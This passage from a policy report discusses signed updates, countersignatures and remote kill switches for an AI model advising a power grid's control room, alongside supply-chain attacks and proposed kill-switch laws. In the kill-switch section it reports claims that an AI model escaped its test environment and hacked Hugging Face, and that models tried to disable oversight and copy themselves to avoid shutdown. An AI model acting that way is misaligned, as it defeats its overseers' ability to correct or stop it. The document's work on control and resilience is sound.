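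If five operators each made 10,000 recommendations a day in parallel runs, together they would collect 30,000 in less than 15 hours, but the pooled results would only help to find faults that all five grids could trigger. Members could also install updates on different days. The country that installs a version first takes the greatest risk, so the others have an incentive to wait and watch. A rota would share that risk, provided that members could skip a turn when a storm was coming or the grid was short of capacity.

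## Signing updates so that neither side can act alone

Testing version 8 of the grid model achieves little if somebody can install a different file afterwards. The operator's machines need to reject any version that the right people haven't approved, even if it arrives through the usual channel. Digital signatures make this possible, but the protection depends on who holds the signing keys.

### What a signature proves

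The vendor begins with two mathematically related numbers. It keeps one of them, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to the operator. To sign an update, the vendor computes the file's fingerprint and combines it with the private key. The result is the signature, a short string that travels with the file. The operator computes the fingerprint again from the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. In symbols, the vendor sends the file f together with

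s = Sign(k, H(f))

and the operator accepts f only if Verify(K, H(f), s) succeeds. H computes the fingerprint, k is the private key and K is the public key.

Nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without k, and changing a single character of f makes the check fail. A successful check therefore proves that someone with access to the vendor's private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest or acting freely, that the model gives good advice, or that the file is current. The check also relies on the operator having the correct copy of K, so the two sides should exchange public keys in person before the first update.

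### Trusted channels that carried malicious code

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes a network-monitoring product called Orion. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company in 2019, and nearly 18,000 customers later received a compromised update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that the attackers' program checked every second whether the company was building Orion. When a build began, the program swapped one source file for a malicious version, and it restored the original when the build ended. SolarWinds found that its stored source code had never changed. The swap probably happened before the update was signed, as Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* infers, so the company put its own valid signature on the backdoor.

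Testing might not have caught the backdoor either. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) found that it stayed inactive for 12 to 14 days, then checked for security tools and a working internet connection before acting. The ten-day timetable for a routine grid update would have ended before the backdoor became active, and on quarantined machines it would have stayed inactive indefinitely. Rebuilding Orion from the stored source code would have revealed that the shipped version was different, but Huawei's inspectors struggled to perform this kind of check, and it isn't possible with model weights.

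The second case began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) identified backdoors in three official updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. On 27 June attackers used M.E.Doc to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data but was disguised as ransomware. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* reported that they had stolen an administrator's credentials and redirected the update server's traffic to their own machine. NotPetya spread by this route for only about three hours and 20 minutes, but Ukrainian police counted more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. The backdoor also collected each company's official registration number, so the attackers could have targeted a single power company.

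Accounts conflict on whether M.E.Doc signed its updates. CNCF's *NotPetya*, an entry in a software foundation's catalogue of such attacks, suggests that the attackers obtained the signing keys, while MalwareTips' *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread* describes an updater that didn't use signed files. SolarWinds is therefore better evidence than M.E.Doc about trusting a signature, though M.E.Doc is still evidence about trusting an update channel.

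A buyer's countersignature would have helped more against NotPetya than against the SolarWinds backdoor. The backdoored June update was five days old when NotPetya struck, and ESET found no backdoor in the seven updates before it. A customer that countersigned each update only after a week of testing would have been running a clean version that day. The SolarWinds backdoor went out in the spring of 2020 and was discovered in December, so a week's wait would have made no difference. Delay can also increase the risk. In May 2017 the attackers pushed a different ransomware program three days after a backdoored update, but M.E.Doc had released a clean update in between. ESET suspects this is why the attack infected so few machines. If so, customers who updated promptly were safer.

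### Dividing authority between keys

The Update Framework, begun in 2009, is an open specification for update systems. Its designers assumed that attackers would eventually steal a key, so they divided authority among several roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | A stolen key staying valid for ever |
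| Targets | The names, sizes and fingerprints of approved files | Installation of a file nobody approved |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current lists | Combining lists that never belonged together |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the current snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Hiding a newer release from the customer |

The operator's machine works through these in order, first checking whether the root keys have changed. It then fetches the small timestamp file to see whether anything is new. If so, it fetches the snapshot, the targets list, and finally the model itself, whose size and fingerprint must match those on the list. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp has its own key. An automated system has to sign the timestamp frequently, so that key must stay online, where intruders can reach it more easily. The other keys can stay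 offline, and a thief who has only the timestamp key can't approve a file.

Each role can also have a threshold, a minimum number of signatures from different keys. For a vendor and a buyer, the root role matters most, because whoever controls it can rewrite the other rules. If each side holds two root keys and the threshold is two, the vendor could sign with both of its keys and remove the buyer from the scheme. Raising the threshold to three means at least one signature must come from each side. Changing the root keys also requires enough signatures under both the old list and the new one, so an intruder can't just introduce a new set.

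Old updates are dangerous because their signatures remain genuine. In a replay, or rollback, attack, an attacker saves a copy of version 5, waits until its flaws are public and sends it again. The operator's machine prevents this by recording the highest list number it has accepted and rejecting anything lower. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the current list so that the operator never learns about version 9. Expiry dates expose this, because a list that nobody has renewed becomes invalid. The Update Framework's *Security* states the principle as "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." An attacker can also inflate the list numbers so that genuine later updates look old. The specification lets customers recover from this once the owners have replaced the affected keys.

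Someone who controls the connection can still block an update, and the framework can at most alert the operator that something is wrong.

Expiry dates require regular renewal, which Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls "by far the most controversial part" of the framework. If a control-room product stops the model when the timestamp expires, a vendor that holds the timestamp key can shut the model down by not renewing the timestamp. The operator's machine should instead refuse new updates and raise an alarm, but keep running the model it has. A buyer should test for this by disconnecting the machine and setting its clock past the expiry date.

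### Separating the store from the instruction

Cars posed a further problem, because vehicles of the same model contain different parts and need different combinations of updates. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), carmakers could either tailor updates to each vehicle on demand, which required signing keys on an online server, or keep the keys offline and give up the tailoring.

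Uptane, an extension of the same ideas for vehicles, uses two repositories. The Image repository stores every approved piece of software, and people sign its contents fairly rarely, with keys they can keep offline. The automated Director repository selects which of those pieces each vehicle should install. A vehicle that does the full check installs a file only if both repositories have signed the same size and fingerprint for it. An intruder who takes over the Director can therefore choose only among approved files, while one who takes over the Image repository can add a malicious file but can't direct any vehicle to install it.

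Carmakers normally run both repositories, but a grid agreement could have the vendor run the store and the operator issue the instructions. Uptane can also require several parties to sign identical information about the same file, which is close to a countersignature. Uptane doesn't address malicious code inside an approved package, so it would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor.

In Uptane, approved files can carry a release counter, and vehicles refuse any file with a lower counter than the last one. This stops a hijacked Director from sending a car back to vulnerable software. But it would also stop the grid operator from returning to version 7 after a bad version 8, unless the vendor agreed to release version 7 again under a higher number. The operator can avoid this by numbering the instructions separately from the models. Instruction 43 can then name version 7 again, while a replayed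 copy of instruction 41 still fails.

### Signing models

Developers have only recently begun to apply these methods to AI models, which may consist of many large files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any format or size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool lists every file with its fingerprint and then signs the list. Replacing one file of weights therefore invalidates the signature on the whole model. Compressing the weights also invalidates it, so an operator that does this will need a new signature for the compressed version.

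The chip company NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", meaning early test software, in October 2025. Google (2025), whose engineers helped build the tool, listed signatures for training data and tamper-proof records of a model's history as future goals. So a signature on a model today typically covers the finished files, and a buyer can't learn from it how the vendor made them.

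The tool accepts ordinary key pairs or signatures made with Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the customer checks a Sigstore signature against a named account and the organisation that vouches for it. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log designed so that nobody can delete or alter an entry without being detected.

A log of this kind would help against one of the worst possibilities in this field, a special version made for a single country. If the grid operator's machines accept only models whose signatures appear in the log, a vendor under secret orders can't send the operator a unique file without leaving a public trace. The buyer state could compare the entry with those for other customers and ask why they differ. But someone has to check the log, and because it holds only fingerprints, they can tell that two files differ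 but not what the difference does. If each utility has its own custom model, every entry is unique and the comparison is useless. The buyer should also be able to check signatures offline, because the log and the account provider may both be in the vendor's home state.

### The grid operator's scheme

The scheme below assumes a local deployment, with an installer program that checks signatures before it loads anything.

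| Action | Who must sign | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Install new weights, system instructions, filters or serving software, or widen the model's permissions | Vendor and buyer | Both sign one list naming the whole combination |
| Return to an earlier version | Buyer | Only to a version that both sides approved and have not since struck off |
| Restrict the model in an emergency | Vendor | Only restrictions on an agreed list, which lapse after 72 hours |
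| Change the keys, the installer or these rules | Vendor and buyer | At least one root signature from each side |

The first row includes filters and system instructions so that a small configuration change can't bypass the buyer the way CrowdStrike's did in 2024. The operator can still restrict its own model at any time without the vendor's signature.

The buyer's side should have three keys and require any two of them to sign an update. The control-room management, the operator's security team and the national regulator might each hold one. No single employee could then approve an update, and if either the management or the security team was holding up an urgent fix, the regulator could approve it with the other.

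The buyer needs to be able to restore an earlier version without the vendor, which may be slow, unavailable or under orders not to help. But attackers who stole the buyer's keys could use this power to return the grid to a version with a known security flaw. The two sides can reduce this risk by removing dangerous versions from the approved list, though the buyer should always keep at least one version it can restore.

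The vendor has an emergency power because it may see an attack on another customer at three in the morning. It can use this power to stop the grid model from reading outside documents, for example, but not to change weights or add a permission. Each restriction can last up to 72 hours. The urgent test timetable takes about four hours, so this leaves time for a countersigned fix even over a weekend. Unless the buyer countersigns an extension, the vendor may not restrict the same function again for 30 days, since it could otherwise keep renewing the restriction indefinitely. Both periods are illustrative, and the agreement would have to say which emergencies qualify.

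Every order carries a number and an expiry time, so an attacker can't record a restriction and resend it later. The installer also needs a reliable clock, as Uptane requires in vehicles, because anyone who could turn the clock back could prolong a restriction.

The buyer administers the machines, so it could replace the installer and run any software. In practice, the vendor's signature protects the grid against intruders and mistakes, but the buyer is bound only by the contract. Hardware that accepted only software signed with the vendor's key would restrain the buyer too, but it would give a foreign company a veto over what runs on control-room equipment.

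### When a restriction does harm

The vendor's power to withdraw functions in an emergency rests on the assumption that a model that does less is safer, which is often wrong on a power grid. Suppose the model starts giving bad advice about re-energising lines, and the vendor withdraws that function during a storm. If the storm raises the usual 300 cases a day to 1,500, staff working by hand at ten minutes a case would need 250 hours to clear one day's cases, or more than 31 eight-hour shifts. Homes and hospitals would wait longer for power, and the exhausted staff would make mistakes of their own.

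A restriction that adds a check is therefore usually better than one that removes a function. Having a second engineer spend two minutes reviewing each of the 1,500 suggestions would add 50 hours of work a day, a fifth of the work of doing without the model. The agreed list should favour such checks, and let the vendor act alone to remove a function only where the operator has shown in drills that staff can manage without it.

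The shift supervisor should also be able to lift any restriction immediately by recording a reason, which goes to the regulator and the vendor. Otherwise the vendor's emergency key alone could disable important functions for three days, and an intruder who stole it could time the attack for a storm. The supervisor should have this power because they can see the state of the grid, which the vendor can't. They might still lift a restriction that was justified, and the operator would then be responsible for the damage.

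### What a second key costs

Requiring more signatures makes an attack harder, but it also makes a necessary update more likely to be delayed. For illustration, the table assumes that each key has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, each signer is unavailable 5% of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Rule | Chance in a year that an attacker can sign | Share of attempts blocked because signers are missing |
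|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two keys | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either of two keys | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.7% |

In the second row, the chance of a successful attack is 0.01 × 0.01, and the chance that missing signers block an update is 1 − 0.95². In the third row, these are 1 − 0.99² and 0.05². Requiring two of three keys lowers both risks compared with a single key, so the buyer should have three. If the vendor has only one signer, the complete scheme blocks 5.7% of ordinary updates, almost entirely because that signer is sometimes missing. If the vendor also requires two of three keys, the share falls to 1.4%.

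The weak assumption is that the two sides' keys would be compromised independently. Suppose both sides keep their keys in the same make of security device, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that a flaw in it exposes both. An attacker's chance of getting both keys in a year rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared device. Using different equipment and staff for each key therefore reduces the risk more than adding a third or fourth key of the same kind.

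An attacker could also steal the keys in different years, such as one in 2027 and the other in 2031. If nobody notices the first theft or replaces the keys, the chance that an attacker gets both within ten years is about 0.9%. Replacing both keys every year cuts it to 0.1%.

These figures cover only stolen keys. The SolarWinds attackers obtained a valid signature without stealing a key, and a vendor's home state could order it to sign a malicious update. The second signature protects against such updates only to the extent that the buyer's tests catch them. If the buyer's staff approve everything that arrives with a valid vendor signature, the countersignature delays a malicious update but doesn't stop it.

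### Hosted models

In a hosted deployment, the installer runs on the vendor's machines, so the vendor decides whether it checks signatures. The vendor can serve version 9 even if the buyer has countersigned only version 8. The operator receives only the system's recommendations, which look much the same from either version.

The vendor could sign each recommendation together with the version number. According to Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, no production system signs outputs in a way that binds them to a model version. Such a signature would not prove that the version number was correct. It would still have some value in a dispute, because a vendor that gave a false number would have signed a false statement.

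Better evidence has to come from the machine. Vehicles that use Uptane send signed reports with the fingerprint of the software installed on each part and a number that changes every time, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Some server chips can similarly measure software as it loads and sign the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer put there. The operator sends a fresh random number, checks that the report includes it, and compares the fingerprint with the one it countersigned. The measurement has to include the weights, system instructions and filters. The operator also has to encrypt its questions so that only the machine that made the report can read them, because otherwise the vendor could answer from a different machine.

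This moves much of the trust from the vendor to the chip manufacturer, which may be subject to the same home state, though subverting two companies is still harder than subverting one. With such reports, the operator can set its side of the connection to reject recommendations from any version it hasn't countersigned, which makes the countersignature effective again. But the vendor can still stop serving the approved version, and an operator that then refuses the new one has no model.

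## Remote shutdown switches

Even if a buyer can block a new model version by withholding its countersignature, a vendor, cloud company or government may still be able to shut down the current version remotely. Anyone designing an update arrangement has to decide who should have that power and what happens to the critical system when someone uses it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the proposed switches for AI with the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. A refinery can stand idle while engineers look for the fault, but a power grid has to keep running because people use electricity at all times. Turning off the AI that advises a grid's control room is therefore safe only if something else can take over.

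### Where a switch can act

Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish switches by the level at which they act, who has technical control at that level, and how much they stop. The person in control may not be the AI's developer or owner. The table applies this approach to the grid operator's model.

| Level | Who can use the switch | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The vendor or a reseller | Suspend one user | Close the operator's account |
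| Model service | The vendor or its cloud partner | Disable one function | Stop the model for every customer |
| Software licence | Whoever runs the licence server | Refuse to renew one machine | Refuse all renewals in a country |
| Network | The operator, a telephone company or the cloud provider | Block one address | Cut every connection to the vendor |
| Chip | Whoever administers the machine, or the chip maker if it has built in a remote lock | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of that type |
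| Power | The operator or the owner of the data centre | Switch off one server | Cut power to the whole building |

An operator controls the network, chips and power if it runs the AI locally, but can only cut its own connection if another party hosts the AI.

The right level depends on the incident. If an intruder is using an engineer's login, suspending that login may be enough. If the model gives dangerous advice about one substation, the operator can withdraw one permission. If an AI agent has copied itself to machines outside the vendor's control, closing accounts will not stop it, and somebody may have to block network traffic or disconnect equipment that other people are using. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend choosing the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, and working out who controls that measure, how to reach them and how to confirm that it worked. A grid operator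 should have those names and telephone numbers on paper before an incident.

### Shutdown without a switch

A vendor may truthfully tell a buyer that its product has no kill switch, but the buyer could still face a remote shutdown because many products stop working when the vendor fails to do something. For example, software with a licence check contacts the vendor's server every few days and stops if it gets no valid answer. The vendor can disable the software by refusing to renew the licence, but a bankruptcy, a cut cable or a failed server would also stop it.

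An expired certificate can have a similar effect to a remote shutdown switch. A certificate is a signed digital document that identifies the owner of a public key and is valid until a stated date, after which other machines may refuse to connect. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software accidentally left O2's customers in Britain without mobile data for most of a day and disrupted networks in other countries.

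Withholding updates works much more slowly. The model keeps running, but its known flaws accumulate until the operator or its regulator no longer considers it safe to use. A purpose-built switch stops the system within seconds, and because somebody has to activate it, the decision can be logged. The other methods may leave no record of a decision. A buyer should therefore ask what will stop working, and when, if the vendor does nothing for a year, rather than ask about a switch. The clock test suggested for update timestamps will reveal much of the answer.

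### Inverters, trains and buses

There are few documented cases of a supplier disabling equipment in another country. In November 2024, owners of some solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye, in the United States and elsewhere, found that the machines had stopped and were displaying a message that they were not allowed in that country. The shutdown is well attested, and it coincided with a commercial dispute over who could sell the machines there. Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the inverters had been disabled from China, but it couldn't determine how many had stopped or whether any grid had suffered. It is not publicly known whether a person sent a command or an automatic location check locked the machines. Either way, the owners lost the use of their inverters, which suggests that the power to stop foreign equipment can matter even when no government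 is involved.

The evidence is weaker for the hidden radios that Reuters reported in May 2025. Two unnamed people said that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a device could let someone bypass the operator's firewall. But the report didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and nobody published a technical analysis. An undocumented radio may also be a leftover from a standard component. The report is a good reason to inspect equipment, but it doesn't show that anyone planned to use the radios as a shutdown switch.

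Lithuania had already acted on the more ordinary risk of documented remote access. In November 2024 its parliament voted to stop manufacturers from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage plants larger than 100 kilowatts. The rule applied to new plants from May 2025, and existing plants had another year to comply. Operators can keep the equipment and remove only the connection, which is cheaper than a ban. However, the rule doesn't cover smaller systems, and 10,000 rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts each add up to 100 megawatts, as much as a small power station.

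A supplier can also disable equipment without connecting to it. In Poland, several trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and presented their findings in December 2023. They found code that locked a train if it stood still for many days or spent time at the coordinates of certain competitors' workshops. They also found an undocumented sequence of buttons in the cab that unlocked it.

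This is stronger evidence than the reports about inverters, because the researchers had read the code and got the trains running again. Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and took the researchers to court. Whoever wrote the code, the lesson for a buyer is that a locally deployed model's software can contain a shutdown condition triggered by a date, a place or a replaced part, even if the operator cuts every outside connection.

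In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, checked whether manufacturers could shut down its buses remotely. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. Yutong could update its bus's software and diagnose faults over a mobile connection, which also gave it access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. VDL couldn't update its bus remotely. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and Yutong said that it used the data for maintenance and followed local law.

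The test shows how hard it is to separate a shutdown switch from an update channel. Yutong had a legitimate use for the connection, and removing it would also have prevented quick repairs. Ruter planned to tighten its purchasing rules and to delay incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached a bus. The countersignature requirement likewise lets the grid operator examine updates before they are installed.

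### The case for a remote switch, and against it

The safety argument for remote shutdown switches rests on recent incidents. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No US law requires the developers of such models to keep a working way to stop them. A supporter of the bill adds that, in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being shut down. A vendor can see what happens to all its customers, so it could also stop a harmful hosted model everywhere within minutes.

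A power grid's operator can already stop its own AI model, so giving the vendor a remote switch helps only when the operator's staff have not noticed the danger, can't act or refuse to. This can happen, for example, when a model gives plausible but harmful advice for days. But the vendor could often deal with such cases by phoning the control room.

O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, objects that a mandatory switch is a deliberate vulnerability that attackers will try to exploit, and that it would put power grids and water systems at risk. He compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the flaw that Matt Blaze found in 1994 let users encrypt their messages while evading the government's access,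 but did not let outsiders listen in. The episode is better evidence that a mandatory mechanism may fail when the government needs it.

O'Grady's objection is also weaker for hosted models, because their vendors, or a thief with the right credentials, can already turn them off. It is strong for local deployments, because the vendor would have to add a connection and a command that the operator's machines don't otherwise need.

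False alarms may be a more common problem than theft. A vendor that fears blame for a disaster has a reason to stop the model on weak evidence, especially if stopping it harms others rather than the vendor. Coercion is the remaining danger. A statute may restrict who can order a shutdown and why, but the command works for anyone who can force the vendor's staff to send it. O'Grady asks why any foreign government would run American AI agents under these conditions.

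A rough calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let r be the number of incidents a year that only the remote switch would stop, D the damage it would prevent in each, f the number of wrongful shutdowns a year, and S the cost of one. The switch is worth having if

r D > f S

Suppose the switch prevents damage of 100 million once in 50 years, and someone uses it wrongly once in five years. It saves an average of 2 million a year. If a sudden stop costs 20 million, wrongful shutdowns cost an average of 4 million a year, and the switch does the grid more harm than good. If the operator has prepared well enough that a stop costs only 2 million, wrongful shutdowns cost 0.4 million a year and the switch is worthwhile.

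The averages make the switch look better than it is, though, because an attacker can choose when to use it. If a thief or hostile government used it once in 50 years, during a storm when a stop would cost 100 million, that would cancel the whole benefit. Preparing for a sudden stop therefore does more good than arguing over who should hold the switch. It also makes the system less vulnerable to accidents such as an expired certificate.

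### Proposed laws in the United States and Britain

None of the main proposals for an AI kill switch had become law by early December 2026. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when.

The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a US bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced on 23 July. It would have the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, end users' access and suspend particular accounts. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress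 passes it first or somebody reintroduces it.

The department could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a loss of control in which the model pursues goals nobody intended. Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The definition leaves out incidents during structured testing, and O'Grady objects that this excludes the events that prompted the bill.

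Some of the bill's provisions would help operators of critical systems. When the department writes its rules, it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. An order would have to be proportionate. The vendor would have to preserve the weights and tell affected operators as far as practicable, though not necessarily before the shutdown. The vendor could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but the order would stay in force during the department's review, which could take five days. The bill provides no such appeal for a foreign grid operator.

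The bill would reach hosted systems abroad because it doesn't limit the shutdown power to American users. An order to stop a model on American servers would also stop it for a control room in Europe. The US government had already used an export law in June to make a company withdraw two models, so the bill would add procedures to a power that partly exists. The bill's effect on local deployments is less clear. A vendor is covered because it offers hosted access, but the duty to be able to shut down "such technology" might extend to copies it has delivered to customers. If CISA read the duty that way, the vendor would have to build a remote switch into the grid operator's copy or stop supplying it. A buyer state should ask for an explicit exemption, or at least require the vendor to disclose any such change.

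On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to convene experts to recommend, among other things, how to create a kill switch and have independent bodies keep checking that it works (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order did not require a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified shutdown procedures and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

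California would use its proposed shutdown power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Several of the largest AI companies are in California, so a state order could also stop a hosted model abroad unless the eventual law prevents it. A foreign operator would then depend on a state government as well as a national one.

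Britain has debated shutdown powers as a buyer of AI. In the House of Commons, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones then proposed emergency powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net". A power over British data centres would not stop a model running in Texas, but it could cut off a foreign hospital that used a model hosted in Britain.

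The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office argued that blocking access in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing models elsewhere, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a fair answer to fears about dangerous models anywhere in the world, but a poor one for a faulty model in a British control room, where blocking access would remove the source of the bad advice. In October the minister for AI, Narayan, instead announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

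The government has also proposed something close to a switch of its own. Its amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers direct providers of essential services to restrict, disable or remove products that pose a risk to national security, wherever the supplier is based. Each direction would have to be proportionate and allow a reasonable time to comply, though ministers could keep it secret. This suits a buyer state better than a command to the vendor, because the order goes to an operator that knows the condition of the grid. But it can't make a vendor keep a service running. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was still in Parliament at the end of the month, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

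### Designing the grid to survive a stop

The grid operator needs a safe state, a condition in which the grid can run without causing harm while the AI is off. Shutting down the model must not disable the protective relays, which disconnect a line when its current becomes dangerous, or the ordinary automatic controls that match generation to demand from second to second. The last approved dispatch schedule can remain in force for an hour or two while a simpler program prepares the next one. Fuel costs will rise, but customers will still have power.

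Switching is harder to interrupt safely because it happens in steps. To make a line safe for a repair crew, staff open the breakers at both ends, isolate the line and then earth it. If the model supplies these steps one at a time and stops after the second, the line may be left disconnected but not earthed. The model should therefore deliver the full written sequence before anyone begins, and the grid must be safe to leave at any intermediate step. Engineers can then finish or reverse the work without the model. Recommendations that nobody has started should expire when the model stops, so that staff don't act on them hours later.

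If the AI is shut down, staff can't make all 10,000 of its daily decisions by hand. At ten minutes each, these would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which decisions are necessary for safety and which only save money. If 600 a day are necessary, including the 300 about re-energising lines, they would take 100 hours, or 12 to 13 shifts. In the first ten minutes after a shutdown, the control room would miss about 70 recommendations. Only about four of these would be necessary for safety, and four engineers could deal with them.

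In the storm described earlier, with 1,500 re-energising cases, the plan fails, because the necessary decisions take 300 hours, or nearly 38 shifts. An operator that can call on 20 engineers a day could handle 960 cases and would fall behind by 840. It therefore passes this test on an ordinary day and fails it when an enemy would be most likely to use the switch. It could train more people, keep a simpler program for the routine cases, or run a second model from another supplier. Until it has done so, no one outside the control room should be able to stop the whole model during a storm. (These figures are illustrative, but an operator can get its own from a drill in which somebody turns the model off without warning, on a mild night to begin with.)

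The operator also needs a local switch that can stop the model without the vendor. Logging in to the vendor's website isn't enough, because the website may be down or an intruder may have changed the password. The switch should let the control room withdraw the model's permissions and cut its connection, and it should run on equipment that the model can't reach or alter. Staff can test the switch by disconnecting the site from the internet and then trying to stop the model. If the model is deployed locally, they should also check that it keeps running after the disconnection until they stop it.

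Any remote power the vendor has over a local deployment should be limited to the short-lived restrictions in the signing scheme. The vendor doesn't need a command that stops the whole deployment, since the operator can do that itself and the regulator can order it to. Every remote restriction should create a record of who ordered it, when, why and what it changed. The operator and the regulator should both get copies, because a vendor or intruder could alter a log that only the vendor holds. Restrictions must leave the weights and settings intact, so that the model can return within minutes when the supervisor lifts one. Its tools might stay disabled at first, in case the vendor was right to restrict it. A drill with a harmless restriction would show whether staff know how to restore the model.

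A hosted model can't meet the last requirement by technical means. The operator can record when the answers stopped, but only the vendor can restart the model. The contract can set a deadline for restoring service and require warning before any non-urgent shutdown. Even ten minutes' warning would let engineers finish a switching sequence. If the vendor gives no warning, the operator has only its safe state and trained staff to rely on, so it should not give a hosted model more work than those staff could handle themselves.

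## Cut-offs ordered by the vendor's own government

A contract can oblige a vendor to warn the grid operator before a shutdown and to restore the service by a deadline. Neither promise helps much if the vendor's government forbids it to supply the operator at all, because the vendor can be prosecuted for defying its government but usually faces only a claim for damages for breaking the contract. Many contracts rule out even that claim when a change in the law caused the breach.

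### How sanctions and export controls work

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the US Treasury can impose sanctions on a person, company or institution, and American firms must then stop doing business with it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers technology. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies a technology to a given country or kind of user, or for a given purpose. Chavez (2026) notes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that the government can also revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

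The department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without a general rule or public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Both powers can stop updates as well as access. A firm barred from serving a customer is also barred from sending it patches, and sending new weights abroad is itself an export. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. The law on hosted models is less certain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An operator that runs its model locally can keep it running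 through a cut-off, but the vendor's government has a firmer legal basis for blocking that model's next update than for ending a hosted customer's access.

The two kinds of loss also develop at different speeds. In the grid example, losing a hosted model costs the engineers 100 hours a day from the first day, for the decisions that safety requires. An operator with a local copy loses nothing at first. Suppose that a new flaw then comes to light every 30 days, that nobody can fix it, and that each flaw carries a 0.02% chance a day of a successful attack. (These figures are illustrative.) The number of open flaws keeps growing, so the expected number of attacks grows with the square of the cut-off's length in days, D:

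expected attacks ≈ 0.0002 × D² / (2 × 30)

The chance of an attack is about 0.1% for a 19-day cut-off and about 36% for a year-long one. The vendor's government can license maintenance during the cut-off, as the US government did for Huawei's networks, but it also decides when the licence ends.

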